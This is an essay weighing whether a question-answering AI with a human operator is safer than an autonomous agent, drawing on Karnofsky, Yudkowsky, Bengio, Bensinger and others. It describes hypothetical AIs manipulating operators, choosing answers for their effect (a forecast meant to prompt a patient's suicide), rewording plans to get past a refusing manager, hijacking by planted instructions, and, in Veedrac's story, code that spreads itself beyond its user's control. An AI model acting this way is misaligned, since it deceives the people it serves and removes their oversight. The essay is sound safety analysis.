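# Is an AI that only answers questions, with a human who carries out its answers, less dangerous than an AI that acts on its own?

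## The two arrangements and what it would mean for one to be safer

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. The idea attracted researchers because an AI with no bank account, machinery or access to other computers cannot do much unless somebody reads its answers and acts on them. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed methods for controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

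Much of the remaining danger comes from the ordinary use of an oracle. People ask it questions so they can act on the answers, and *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even perfect confinement doesn't stop an oracle from affecting the world in this way. In this report, the operator is the person who asks the questions and carries out the answers, and the pair is the oracle and its operator together. If the operator carries out the answers reliably, the pair starts to look much like an autonomous agent, meaning an AI that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving or performing each one. How much safety the operator still adds is an open question.

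### One factory, run two ways

Suppose a factory's owners want to cut running costs by a tenth, and they let the plant manager ask a capable AI model how to do it. The model recommends running the furnaces at night when power is cheap, dropping one of two solvent suppliers, and servicing the pumps every seven weeks instead of every four. The manager reads this plan, phones the supplier and rewrites the schedule. In this report, a plan is a proposed sequence of actions for achieving a stated result, whoever carries them out. We call the manager the operator, and the manager and model together the pair.

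Now suppose the owners use the same model as an autonomous agent, without the manager. They connect it to the scheduling software, the purchasing account and the plant controls, give it the same target and leave it unsupervised. It may well arrive at the same plan. If a seven-week service interval is going to make a pump leak, the pump will leak in both cases, unless the manager spots the problem and declines to make the change, or works slowly enough for someone to find the first leak before the change reaches the other pumps.

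Google has done something close to this with the cooling of its data centres. In 2016 it began using an AI system that recommended changes for human operators to vet and carry out. By 2018 a successor controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the newer system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and chooses the actions that should use the least energy. The operators had complained that carrying out the earlier recommendations took too much effort and supervision. When the engineers gave the system direct control, they also confined it to a narrower operating range, had the local control system check each instruction against its own limits, and let the operators take back control at any time. Real cases usually involve several changes at once, unlike the imaginary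 factory, where the only difference is whether there is a manager.

### Report or execute

Holden Karnofsky gave the plainest description of the difference between the two arrangements in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". On his account, both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions also scored well, whereas the agent executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best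 one for the driver to follow.

Karnofsky had also sketched the idea as a program that predicts the outcome of every available action, scores each outcome and reports the action with the highest score. If the last line executed that action instead of reporting it, the tool would become an agent. He thought this was reassuring because programmers who can separate the calculation from the last step can choose what that step does, and he expected an AI in tool mode to be far safer.

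In an earlier exchange about an AI that only reports predictions (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), the programmer Jaan Tallinn observed that someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program, which would ask the AI what to do next, do it, and ask again. The combined system would act on the world with nobody checking, even though nobody had altered the AI. The master program would replace the human operator, but it wouldn't need sleep, have scruples or understand what the plan was for. So if an AI with a human operator is safer than an autonomous agent, the added safety must come from properties that the human has and the master program lacks.

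Karnofsky's description does not fit every oracle. He distinguished his tool from other writers' "AI trapped in a box" because he pictured a tool as having no motive to mislead anyone. The definition of an oracle used here concerns only the channel through which the AI affects the world, so it covers both a harmless route-finder and a scheming AI in a box. How often the plans are harmful depends heavily on which kind the operator has.

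I assume from here on that the pair counts as an agent. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* lists four things one expects an agent to have: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of its situation, and the capacity to plan. The factory pair has all four, with the manager setting the goal and carrying out the actions while the model does most of the planning. Someone could still dispute the label, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term has no standard definition. The assumption rules out the quick answer that an oracle is safe because it isn't an agent, but it leaves open whether an agent that acts through a human, who is slow and may have qualms, does less damage than one that acts directly.

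Many other arrangements fall between these two and keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or perform a step before it takes effect. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes some systems that pause for confirmation before every consequential action and others that run freely until a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation, makes them stop and ask. It treats the level of autonomy as a setting in the software around the model that can be adjusted for each task.

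Users do adjust how much approval an AI needs. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, requires approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions taken through the company's public interface, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These percentages are approximate because Claude made the classifications with limited information about what customers had built around it. Still, they show that the same model already works under both arrangements, sometimes for the same person in the same week. A user who clicks "approve" does less than the plant manager, who has to call the supplier and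 may learn something from the call.

### Which harms, and how bad

"Less dangerous" could mean several things, and the human's presence does not affect them all in the same way.

Loss of control here means harm that the AI's proposals or actions cause against its users' wishes. Misuse means harm that the user intends or knowingly accepts. The leaking pump is an example of loss of control. It would be misuse if the manager asked for the cheapest way to get rid of used solvent and then willingly dumped it in the river.

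This is a broader sense of "loss of control" than the official ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve "loss of control scenario" for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under either definition, an obedient manager could wreck the factory on an oracle's advice without any loss of control, because the off switch would have worked throughout. The pair would then look safer only because of how the term is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives some support for the broader sense, arguing that humans can lose control through disruption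 alone, without the AI gaining any.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the risks more finely, according to who has bad intent. In misuse the user does, in what the paper calls misalignment the AI does, and in mistakes nobody does, but the AI causes harm without realising it. Those distinctions matter to an engineer choosing a remedy. This report counts both misalignment and mistakes as loss of control, because in either case the manager reviewing the pump plan has much the same task of noticing that something is wrong with it.

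Misuse has to be treated separately because the operator's conscience is no safeguard when the operator is the wrongdoer. Measures that reduce one danger can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, an oracle that never proposes anything its operator would dislike is good to have only if the operator is decent.

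Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The two also need to be considered separately, because a human check can change one without changing the other. A careful manager might prevent nine in ten accidents but leave the worst one just as likely, because the plan that leads to it looked sound. Working through the pumps one at a time may still make a flood much smaller, even if the manager never prevents an accident.

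### A model of harm per day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky had criticised, answered him the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Most of the reply concerns the hidden difficulties of designing a safe planning oracle. Near the end, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone deciding to build such a system ought to understand at a technical level what routing its plans through a person accomplishes. He had thought about what is gained, and how much, when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but conceded that he hadn't "made too much progress on saying it precisely".

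A rough formula can at least keep the possible gains apart. The one below comes from no published source and estimates nothing. It is a bookkeeping device:

**H = n × h × (1 − d × r) × s**

- H is the expected harm per day.
- n is the number of plans carried out per day, counting any that the operator stops at the last step.
- h is the share of those plans that are harmful.
- d is the chance of detection, meaning that the operator recognises a harmful plan as harmful before acting on it.
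- r is the chance of refusal, meaning that the operator declines to carry out a plan after recognising it as harmful.
- s is the average harm a plan does before someone stops it.

The autonomous agent has no operator to detect or refuse anything, so d × r is zero and its harm per day is n × h × s.

An operator can refuse a plan as harmful only after recognising the harm, so the chance of stopping a harmful plan is the detection rate, d, multiplied by the rate of refusal once harm is recognised, r. Suppose a manager with d = 0.8 and r = 0.9 receives 100 harmful plans. The manager recognises 80 of them and refuses 72. The other 28 go ahead: 20 that looked harmless and 8 that the manager recognised as harmful but carried out anyway, perhaps under pressure from the owners. Even if the manager refused every plan they recognised as harmful, the 20 would still go ahead. A manager who always refused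 in this way but recognised only one harmful plan in ten would carry out 90 of the 100 in good faith.

In the next case, the pair carries out 20 plans a day and the agent carries out 1,000. We keep d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, but assume that the slower pace halves the average damage because people have more time to see it and step in.

| | Pair | Autonomous agent | Pair as a fraction of agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
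| Plans per day (n) | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Share harmful (h) | same | same | 1 |
| Share of harmful plans that go ahead (1 − d × r) | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Average harm (s) | half | full | 0.5 |
| Harm per day (H) | | | 0.0028 |

The pair does 0.0028 times as much harm as the agent. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, and each harmful plan does $100,000 of damage on average under the agent. Accidents then cost the factory $100,000 a day with the agent and $280 a day with the pair.

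The figures are invented, but they show how the factors combine. Most of the difference in harm comes from the human being slow. Pace alone reduces the harm fiftyfold, while noticing and refusing, which is probably what most people picture when they think of human oversight, reduces it by a factor of about 3.6. But the slower pace also means that the pair does only a fiftieth of the work. Per plan, the pair causes about a seventh (0.14) of the agent's harm. If the owners need 1,000 plans a day and hire fifty managers to carry them out, the total harm is also about a seventh of the agent's, not a 357th, assuming that damage still comes to light as early with fifty managers as with one.

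The formula also ignores what the managers cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a comparable toy model, also conceptual, that compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. When that harm is about a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. The figure drops to 8% when the harm is 80% of the review cost, and to zero when the harm exceeds the review cost. The harm per action rises as more actions go unreviewed, because errors build on earlier errors that nobody caught. The formula for H leaves out this compounding, so it may make the agent look safer than it is. However, *Data Governance* assumes that review removes all the expected harm from an action, as though d × r were 1, which leaves out most of what is in dispute about the human.

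The factory calculation depends heavily on three assumptions: the AI is the same in both arrangements, h is the same, and no single plan can end everything. The value of h could differ because owners might restrict a directly connected system more tightly, as Google did, and because an AI that can predict its operator's reactions might propose different plans from one that acts alone. Averages make sense for leaks and bad purchases, because the factory survives them and can correct its mistakes. If one plan would end everything, halving s is irrelevant, and the outcome depends on whether the operator recognises and refuses that particular plan. A d of 0.8 on pump schedules may be a poor guide to whether the operator would do so.

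## The case that the human makes the pair safer

People who think the pair is safer usually start from what an AI can't do when it can only give answers. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) accepted that oracles (AIs that only answer questions) are "not particularly safe", because people can fall for traps or social engineering (manipulation that gets someone to hand over access or information), or come to depend on the oracle. He still held that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs, meaning AIs without that restriction, and that engineers can add many further precautions.

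### The inclusion argument

The word "strictly" suggests an argument about sets. Take everything the factory's AI could bring about by answering the plant manager's questions, and call that set O. Then connect the same AI to the purchasing account and the plant controls, and call the set of things it could now bring about A. The connected AI has lost nothing, because it can still write to the manager and ask for whatever it would have recommended as an oracle. So O lies inside A, and the worst outcome in O can't be worse than the worst outcome in A:

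**worst harm in O ≤ worst harm in A**

Some outcomes are in A but not in O. The connected AI could change every service schedule before anyone has read about the change, or after the manager has said no.

This is a good argument, partly because it rests on so few assumptions. It holds whether the AI is clever or stupid and whether the manager is careful or careless. But it doesn't show how much safer the oracle is. If the manager promptly does whatever the AI recommends, O contains nearly everything in A, and "strictly safer" may mean only slightly safer. The argument also compares only the worst cases. That is the right comparison for someone who fears a hostile AI, but a well-behaved AI may do less harm when it has more options. If a pump bursts at night, the connected AI can close the valve within a second, while the oracle has to wait for the manager to wake up and ask.

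The comparison also holds fixed several things that owners may well change, such as how much they use the AI. With the invented factory figures, the pair does 0.14 times as much harm per plan as the agent. The owners would cancel that advantage if they ran a little over seven times as many plans through managers as they would have trusted to an agent. I don't find this far-fetched. A nervous owner might let an agent run only the cooling, but be willing to ask an oracle about suppliers, staffing and fire doors because a person will look at the answers.

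The argument also holds only if the operator adds no harm of their own. A manager can unlock doors, sign orders and do physical work, and may misread "seven weeks" as "seventeen" or ask the oracle how to dump solvent without getting caught. Harm that starts with the manager may lie outside A, so the inequality doesn't cover it.

False confidence in the human's checking can do as much damage as either of these. Google's engineers put extra limits on their cooling system when they gave it direct control. Suppose similar limits in the factory would block 90 of every 100 harmful plans from an agent, but the owners leave them out of the pair because the manager is checking. The manager in the earlier example stops 72 of every 100 harmful plans, so 28 go ahead, compared with 10 for the agent. Even if the slower pace halves the damage from each, the pair does 1.4 times as much harm per proposed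 plan as the agent. With the same limits, the pair would have been safer than the agent, as the inclusion argument implies.

### An oracle with no aims of its own

So far the AI has been the same in both arrangements. The case for the pair is stronger if the question-answering AI is deliberately designed differently, because it might then have no reason to propose anything harmful.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an AI that only answers questions, which they call a Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others and working towards them). They think an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Limiting an AI to answering questions reduces its affordances. The Scientist AI would also have no goals,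 which they think would remove most of the risk of losing control of it, even if it were very intelligent.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data, and weights each theory by how well it fits and how short it is. With the customary base of 2 for the length penalty, the rule is:

**weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length in bits)**

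A theory ten bits longer than its rival must make the data about a thousand times more probable to get the same weight. A separate part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the weighted theories.

Suppose the plant manager asks whether a pump will leak during the first year of servicing it every seven weeks. The theory that the seals wear slowly has a weight of 0.7 and implies a 5% chance of a leak. The theory that the solvent eats the seals has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 60% chance. The Scientist AI would answer 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%. An AI that settled on the likelier theory would answer 5%, and the manager might reasonably go ahead. Bengio and colleagues regard such overconfidence as a common fault of ordinary training methods, which let a network put all its weight on one of several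 explanations that fit the data equally well.

The Scientist AI is also meant to estimate the probability that a claim is true, not how likely people are to write it. Language models learn from text full of mistakes and lies. The Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the seals are fine" as an observation to be explained. The seals may be fine, or the writer may sell seals and have a reason to say so.

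The reason to expect such a system to have no aims is the way it would be trained. Each question would have one correct probability, given the world model, and training on a fixed body of data would push the system towards that probability. What people later did with the answers would not affect the training. A system that always gave the correct probability could not choose an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, but they expect more computing power to make it more accurate.

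Self-fulfilling predictions are a problem even for a perfectly accurate oracle. A forecast that a candidate will win may help the candidate win, and if several different forecasts would each come true once published, the oracle must choose among them. The proposed remedy is to ask what would happen in a world where the oracle doesn't exist or has no influence.

All this was a research plan. According to the plan itself, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised subjects whose theories are short enough for a fairly small network to write out. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic liked the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and everything else. For example, an AI that grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it grades highest. The critic also doubted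 that having a single correct answer would leave the AI without choices. Several world models might fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and people might be unable to tell whether a superintelligent system was choosing among them.

A defender of the approach replied that AI systems lie on a spectrum. At one end is a system that learns from a company's share price, taking many actions a second over several years. At the other is a system whose training score depends directly on its outputs and not on anything they cause. Current language models, which learn partly from the results of shorter tasks, fall well short of the share-price end. The defender thought a capable system at that end was almost certain to be a powerful agent, and one at the other end much less likely to be. The critic agreed that there is a spectrum and that the proposals push in the right direction,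 but expected most of the safeguards to fail against superhuman abilities. I think the spectrum is enough to show that training can lower the share of harmful plans (h in the earlier formula), though not to zero.

Lowering h this way could have a drawback. Another commenter pointed out that agency is useful, so a less agentic AI may need more computing power to reach the same ability. If developers are under outside pressure to reach a certain ability, such as curing cancer, they would have to supply that extra power, which might bring back some of the agency. The commenter's extreme example was a developer who abandons ordinary training and picks a network's internal numbers at random until one version performs well, which hardly anyone would call safer. Nobody in the discussion could say which effect would be larger, and the commenter suspected that this might depend on the ability required.

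### Whether following an oracle makes it an agent

In the same discussion, someone objected that if people plan to run the experiments a Scientist AI suggests, or to act on its advice in any way, "then it's an agent". A defender answered that whether a system is an agent depends on what it tries to do, which is determined by how people build it, whatever they later do with its outputs. Others suggested that the model together with the way people use it might be an agent even if the model alone isn't.

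The defender accepted that people can turn an oracle into an agent, but denied that an oracle must be either useless, because nobody acts on its answers, or as much of an agent as any other system. On this account, a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause a certain outcome even when people try to prevent that outcome, so it has to adjust its outputs to what those people will do. An honest oracle chooses its answer by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on how anyone responds.

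At the factory, an AI might have an aim that depends on the pumps going longer between services, while the manager refuses on principle to change the pump schedule. A dangerous agent that knew this would change its approach, perhaps by describing the longer interval as a condition of the warranty or by recommending that the manager be replaced. An honest oracle would put the chance of a leak at 21.5% whatever the manager intended to do, so the refusal would affect only what happened to the pumps.

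I find this persuasive as a reply to the stronger claim. If the oracle is honest, people acting on its answers doesn't give it a stake in the result. But as the defender acknowledged, the argument assumes that someone has built such an oracle. The defender also set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where the answer depends on how people respond to it.

The defender conceded more about plans and feedback loops. The defender said that software like Tallinn's master program could "in principle easily produce dangerous agency" if it also fed the results back to the oracle, much as training on long-run outcomes can. Asking the oracle for plans could also draw more agency out of it, but the defender considered this "much less worrying" and offered to argue the point separately. The other participant thought this was plausibly less worrying, but wasn't certain, and asked for the reasons. Another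 commenter described an ordinary use of an oracle, in which someone asks what code to put in a robot and then installs it. The commenter asked whether an oracle that had learned only to tell the truth could still steer the world when used this way, but nobody answered.

Operators mostly want plans and feedback, which weakens the case that the pair is safer. The plant manager asks for a way to cut costs by a tenth, carries it out, and returns a month later to report that costs fell by only 6% and ask what to try next. These exchanges form a feedback loop that includes a person. Bengio and colleagues warn that repeated questioning of this kind can turn even a Scientist AI into an agent. They add that asking for action plans may bring back some of the danger, because picking the plans most likely to reach a goal can resemble maximising a reward.

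The manager could keep more of the protection by writing the plan and asking the AI only how likely the plan is to cause a leak. A human would then be searching for a clever plan, and can consider perhaps a dozen options in an afternoon. The AI would be less useful to the owners, who presumably consulted it because the manager couldn't find the savings alone.

A Scientist AI would also make the pair safer, mainly because it would be trained to have no aims. This would benefit an inattentive operator almost as much as a vigilant one. The human still matters in this argument, because they set the goals and can stop asking questions.

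### Less autonomy, less risk

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, express a similar preference in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), but theirs does not rely on a new kind of AI. They rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls.

| Type of system | What the model decides | What people still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
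| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of the available branches the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to use a function | Which functions to run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

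Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. In the simplest system, the program only prints the model's output for someone to read, as an oracle does. In a tool-calling system, an inaccurate model may lead to the wrong tool being picked. In a multi-step agent, errors can build on one another, and a fully autonomous agent could end up doing something completely unrelated to what its users wanted. An outsider could also hijack an agent by instructing it to send out confidential information. An oracle can't send the information itself, so the outsider would need it to give an answer that persuades the manager to do so. The manager may well question why an answer about pumps involves emailing customer records to a stranger.

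Mitchell and colleagues gathered descriptions of AI agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, then judged how each benefit and risk changes as autonomy rises. They didn't compare accident rates, so their work is better evidence that risk rises with autonomy than of how much it rises. They also find that more autonomy can increase benefits as well as risks, as it does for assistance. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, though the merits of these depend on the tasks and the kind of human involvement.

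Their scale describes only the software, so it doesn't account for what the human in the pair does with the answers. A programmer who pastes every answer straight into a terminal is still using a "simple processor", even if the answers are entire programs. Yet the pasting gives the model much of the power it would have at the top of the scale. Mitchell and colleagues list misplaced trust among the dangers that compound the others, and this programmer's trust seems to be an example.

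Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the great danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would allow an AI to be highly intelligent and general if people kept it from acting independently, or highly intelligent and autonomous within a narrow field. He calls the systems he favours Tool AI and expects them to help with medicine, science and education while posing risks that society can govern, as it governs those of other powerful technologies.

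If an oracle is general and highly intelligent, its lack of autonomy has to provide most of the protection, which gives the operator a large role. Aguirre requires that people be able to control a tool to a degree that matches its capability, so calling the oracle a tool isn't enough. This condition is hard for the plant manager to meet, because if the owners replace the oracle with a much more capable one, the manager doesn't become any better at checking its plans.

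### The operator these arguments need

The inclusion argument would still hold if the operator were completely obedient, but the safety margin might disappear. The margin is worth much only if the operator resists the traps, manipulation and dependence that Armstrong described. A Scientist AI needs an operator who has decent aims and doesn't let asking and acting become automatic. The schemes of Mitchell and colleagues and of Aguirre require people to use the control that the system leaves them.

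There must be some answers the operator wouldn't act on. If the plant manager never stops anything, d × r is zero, the pair's harm per plan rises from 0.14 to 0.5 of the agent's, and all of the remaining advantage comes from the slower pace. An operator can refuse some plans and still reliably carry out what the oracle proposes, because "reliably" needn't mean "always". If a manager carried out 99 ordinary plans in a row and refused the hundredth because it would poison the river, the owners would still call that manager reliable. They could also get nearly all the work they wanted from the oracle, provided the manager could tell that the hundredth plan was different.

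## The case that the danger lies in the plan, whoever carries it out

A plan to empty solvent tanks into a river will poison the river whether a manager or a machine opens the valve. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued more generally that the danger of advanced AI is in the plans, whether or not an agent is involved. He was answering people who thought the danger would come from something mysterious about agents or self-awareness.

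### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger's argument, which Alex Turner quotes and disputes in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, is about all the plans that could be written in a formal language and would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal. Bensinger's example is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software. Suppose someone draws one of these plans at random, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn, and presses a button that carries it out, knowing only that it would work. Bensinger thought this would very probably kill everyone.

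Any plan for emulating a brain has to include acquiring knowledge and technology that could also do enormous damage. The plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing anyone who might interfere, and Bensinger thought the same was true of plans for almost any goal this hard. People are an obstacle because they use land, energy and food, and because they might build a rival AI. None of this requires malice, since the typical successful plan would not take people's interests into account.

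The weighting by length matters too. If each extra bit halves a plan's weight, as it does for the Scientist AI's theories, the chance of drawing a harmful plan is:

**(total weight of harmful plans that work) ÷ (total weight of all plans that work) **

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised conversation between the forum writer Raemon and the researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect harmful plans to be shorter than safe ones, because describing the pursuit of a goal takes far fewer bits than describing human values. If making a plan safe for people adds 20 bits, and each extra bit halves a plan's weight, then the safe version has about a millionth of the weight of the unsafe one. The real gap could be far larger, since 20 bits is not enough to store three letters of ordinary computer text.

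### The person at the button

If the plant manager replaces the button and does whatever the plan requires, such as ordering parts, signing contracts and hiring builders, the outcome is the same. The slower pace might give other people time to notice, but otherwise the human reduces the danger only by refusing some plans. Bensinger thought people miss this because they picture the AI as a lion, which can't hurt anyone from inside a cage. A confined AI can still cause harm if someone outside follows its plan.

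In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about making AI safe, described a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked where the added safety would come from. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligence sending the DNA sequences for microscopic machines straight to a laboratory and people reading those sequences and retyping them into an email.

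Someone who retypes a DNA sequence isn't examining it, so that example shows only that passing a plan through a person adds no safety by itself. It doesn't show how much safety a person adds by reading the plan and thinking about it.

Ngo suggested a planner that considers only imaginary situations. It might work out how to run a made-up factory without trying to achieve anything in a real one. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce such a planner. Someone could also give it the real world as its imaginary situation, and a plan that would kill the made-up factory's operators might kill the real ones too. Nate Soares, who was moderating, remarked that many readers would still see a difference between a planner that only describes plans that would work and an agent that executes them.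 Yudkowsky agreed, but said, much as Karnofsky had, that the difference amounted to one line of code.

Ngo also wondered whether training could get a planner to spend 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought. But Ngo had in mind systems only somewhat beyond human researchers, and Yudkowsky agreed with him that AI already outperformed people at many tasks without being able to take over the world.

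### Advice chosen for its effect on the reader

Yudkowsky had raised a different problem in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. An AI that reports a plan needs some standard for choosing what to tell the user. If the standard is how accurate the user's beliefs will be afterwards, the AI is searching for statements that have a certain effect on the user. Because the user is part of the world, even an AI told to "just make suggestions" would then be choosing what to say by its effect on the world.

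He illustrated this with an example from a commenter. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that there is no way, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide. The patient's death then gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the AI was right that the patient would soon die.

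Scoring the AI by other standards causes other problems. If it is scored only on how good the outcome is, it might tell the patient something false that leads to an outcome the AI counts as good. If it is scored on the patient's happiness, it might persuade the patient to take drugs.

The patient reads a forecast, not a plan they could refuse, and is harmed by believing it, so requiring human approval for every action wouldn't help. However, the example depends on an AI that chooses answers for their effects, and the Scientist AI is an attempt to build one that doesn't. That design doesn't answer Bensinger's argument as easily, because even an honest oracle could correctly report that a terrible plan would work.

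### Plans that nobody can check

The operator could still make the pair safe by recognising the terrible plans. In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed that humans can't check an AI's output before they use it if it is powerful enough for a "pivotal act", his term for something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He thought such acts were where checking mattered most.

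He reasoned that people would need an AI for such a plan only if they couldn't devise it themselves. The plan would therefore depend on things they didn't know, so they couldn't work out everything it would do. He compared this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics they hadn't discovered.

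People may be able to check a plan even if they couldn't have found it themselves. A proof that took centuries to find may take an afternoon to check, and a computer can do the checking. Yudkowsky accepted this in his conversation with Ngo. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would switch to working on that at once, but he knew of no such theorem.

People can also use experiments to check a plan they don't fully understand. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that supplies a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when nobody can verify by reasoning how the protein will fold. Chemists could still make a little of it to see whether it folds as promised, though they wouldn't learn whether it does something else ten years later. His claim is therefore strongest for plans that people can't try out on a small scale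 and can't undo. Most of what people ask an oracle for doesn't fit that description, though a pivotal act probably does.

### A script for paperclips

An oracle with no aims might still propose something dangerous, as happens in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story by the forum writer Veedrac. The AI in the story is a text-predicting model that has no wants or memory and can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model offers a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

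The user reads the program, works out what it does and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed or placed a large number of orders. One of the many copies of the model might also have written a better-coordinated version of the program, which spread across the local computers, began keeping records, shut down the less organised versions and kept improving. The model had no goal of causing any of this, and suggested an agent because an agent is an effective way to get paperclips.

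The suggested program does much the same job as Tallinn's master program, but here the oracle proposed it. If the user runs it, the pair becomes an autonomous agent. Ideas that would have reached the user one at a time now run as fast as the computers allow, so a single approval removes all the protection that the slower pace provided. An operator who relies on that pace for safety has to watch for plans that would take them out of the process.

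The beginning of the story is more convincing than the end. Language models now write programs that call language models, and programmers run them every day, usually without anything like Veedrac's runaway swarm. The user also found it easy to refuse to run the code. This favours the pair, at least when the oracle has no aims, because a dangerous suggestion may be visible and an operator who reads it can leave it alone. Veedrac acknowledges that refusing would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the code run.

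### How a trained model differs from a random draw

An AI's plans are not chosen at random. Turner distinguishes the claim that most goals would lead an AI to seek power from the claim that most plans for achieving a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Bensinger's argument is about plans. Turner holds that neither claim follows without assumptions about the AI's "psychology", meaning how it gets from its goals to its plans. In the forum discussion of *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, one reader took "psychology" to mean the starting probabilities of the different ways the AI might behave.

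On that reading, the dispute is about which weights apply, since one could describe any source of plans, even a committee of kind and careful engineers, as a weighted random draw. Bensinger's weights depend only on length. A language model's weights come from training on human writing, in which a request to cut costs usually leads to an ordinary memo about suppliers, and from further training on the answers people preferred. In the earlier example, careless plans were a million times as likely as careful ones. If training favours careful plans by a factor of ten million, careful plans become ten times as likely as careless ones. Both factors are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones.

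Bensinger expected trained models to be more like the random draw than like a civilisation of brilliant humans. He argued that a system can imitate people without working like a person inside, just as it can predict clouds without being a cloud. A model also has no successful human plans to copy when no human has achieved the goal. If developers train a model on whether its plans succeed, they push it towards whatever works, which is the same criterion Bensinger uses to select plans. The random draw therefore seems a poor comparison for a model answering a question about pump maintenance, and a better one for a model that has learned from results to do things no person can.

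Developers might also train a model to find good plans even when they are rare. In the discussion of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one commenter calculated that picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits if one in a hundred is good, and about 33 bits if one in ten billion is, which is not obviously hopeless. People could judge some examples, train a model to imitate their judgements and use it to guide the search. A critic replied that at ten hours per judgement, a hundred million plans would take about 100,000 years to judge. The commenter answered that people can rank bad plans by how close they come to being good, so training can start before a good one turns up. Even so, this method works only if people can tell which plans are better, and the operator needs that same ability.

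### The chess objection

Chess programs search very hard for winning moves, and they have beaten grandmasters for decades without hurting anyone. Ngo used this against the argument in the same discussion. The original example was an oracle asked for a plan to cure cancer. Ngo replaced curing cancer with other goals, including winning at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why it should also hold for curing cancer.

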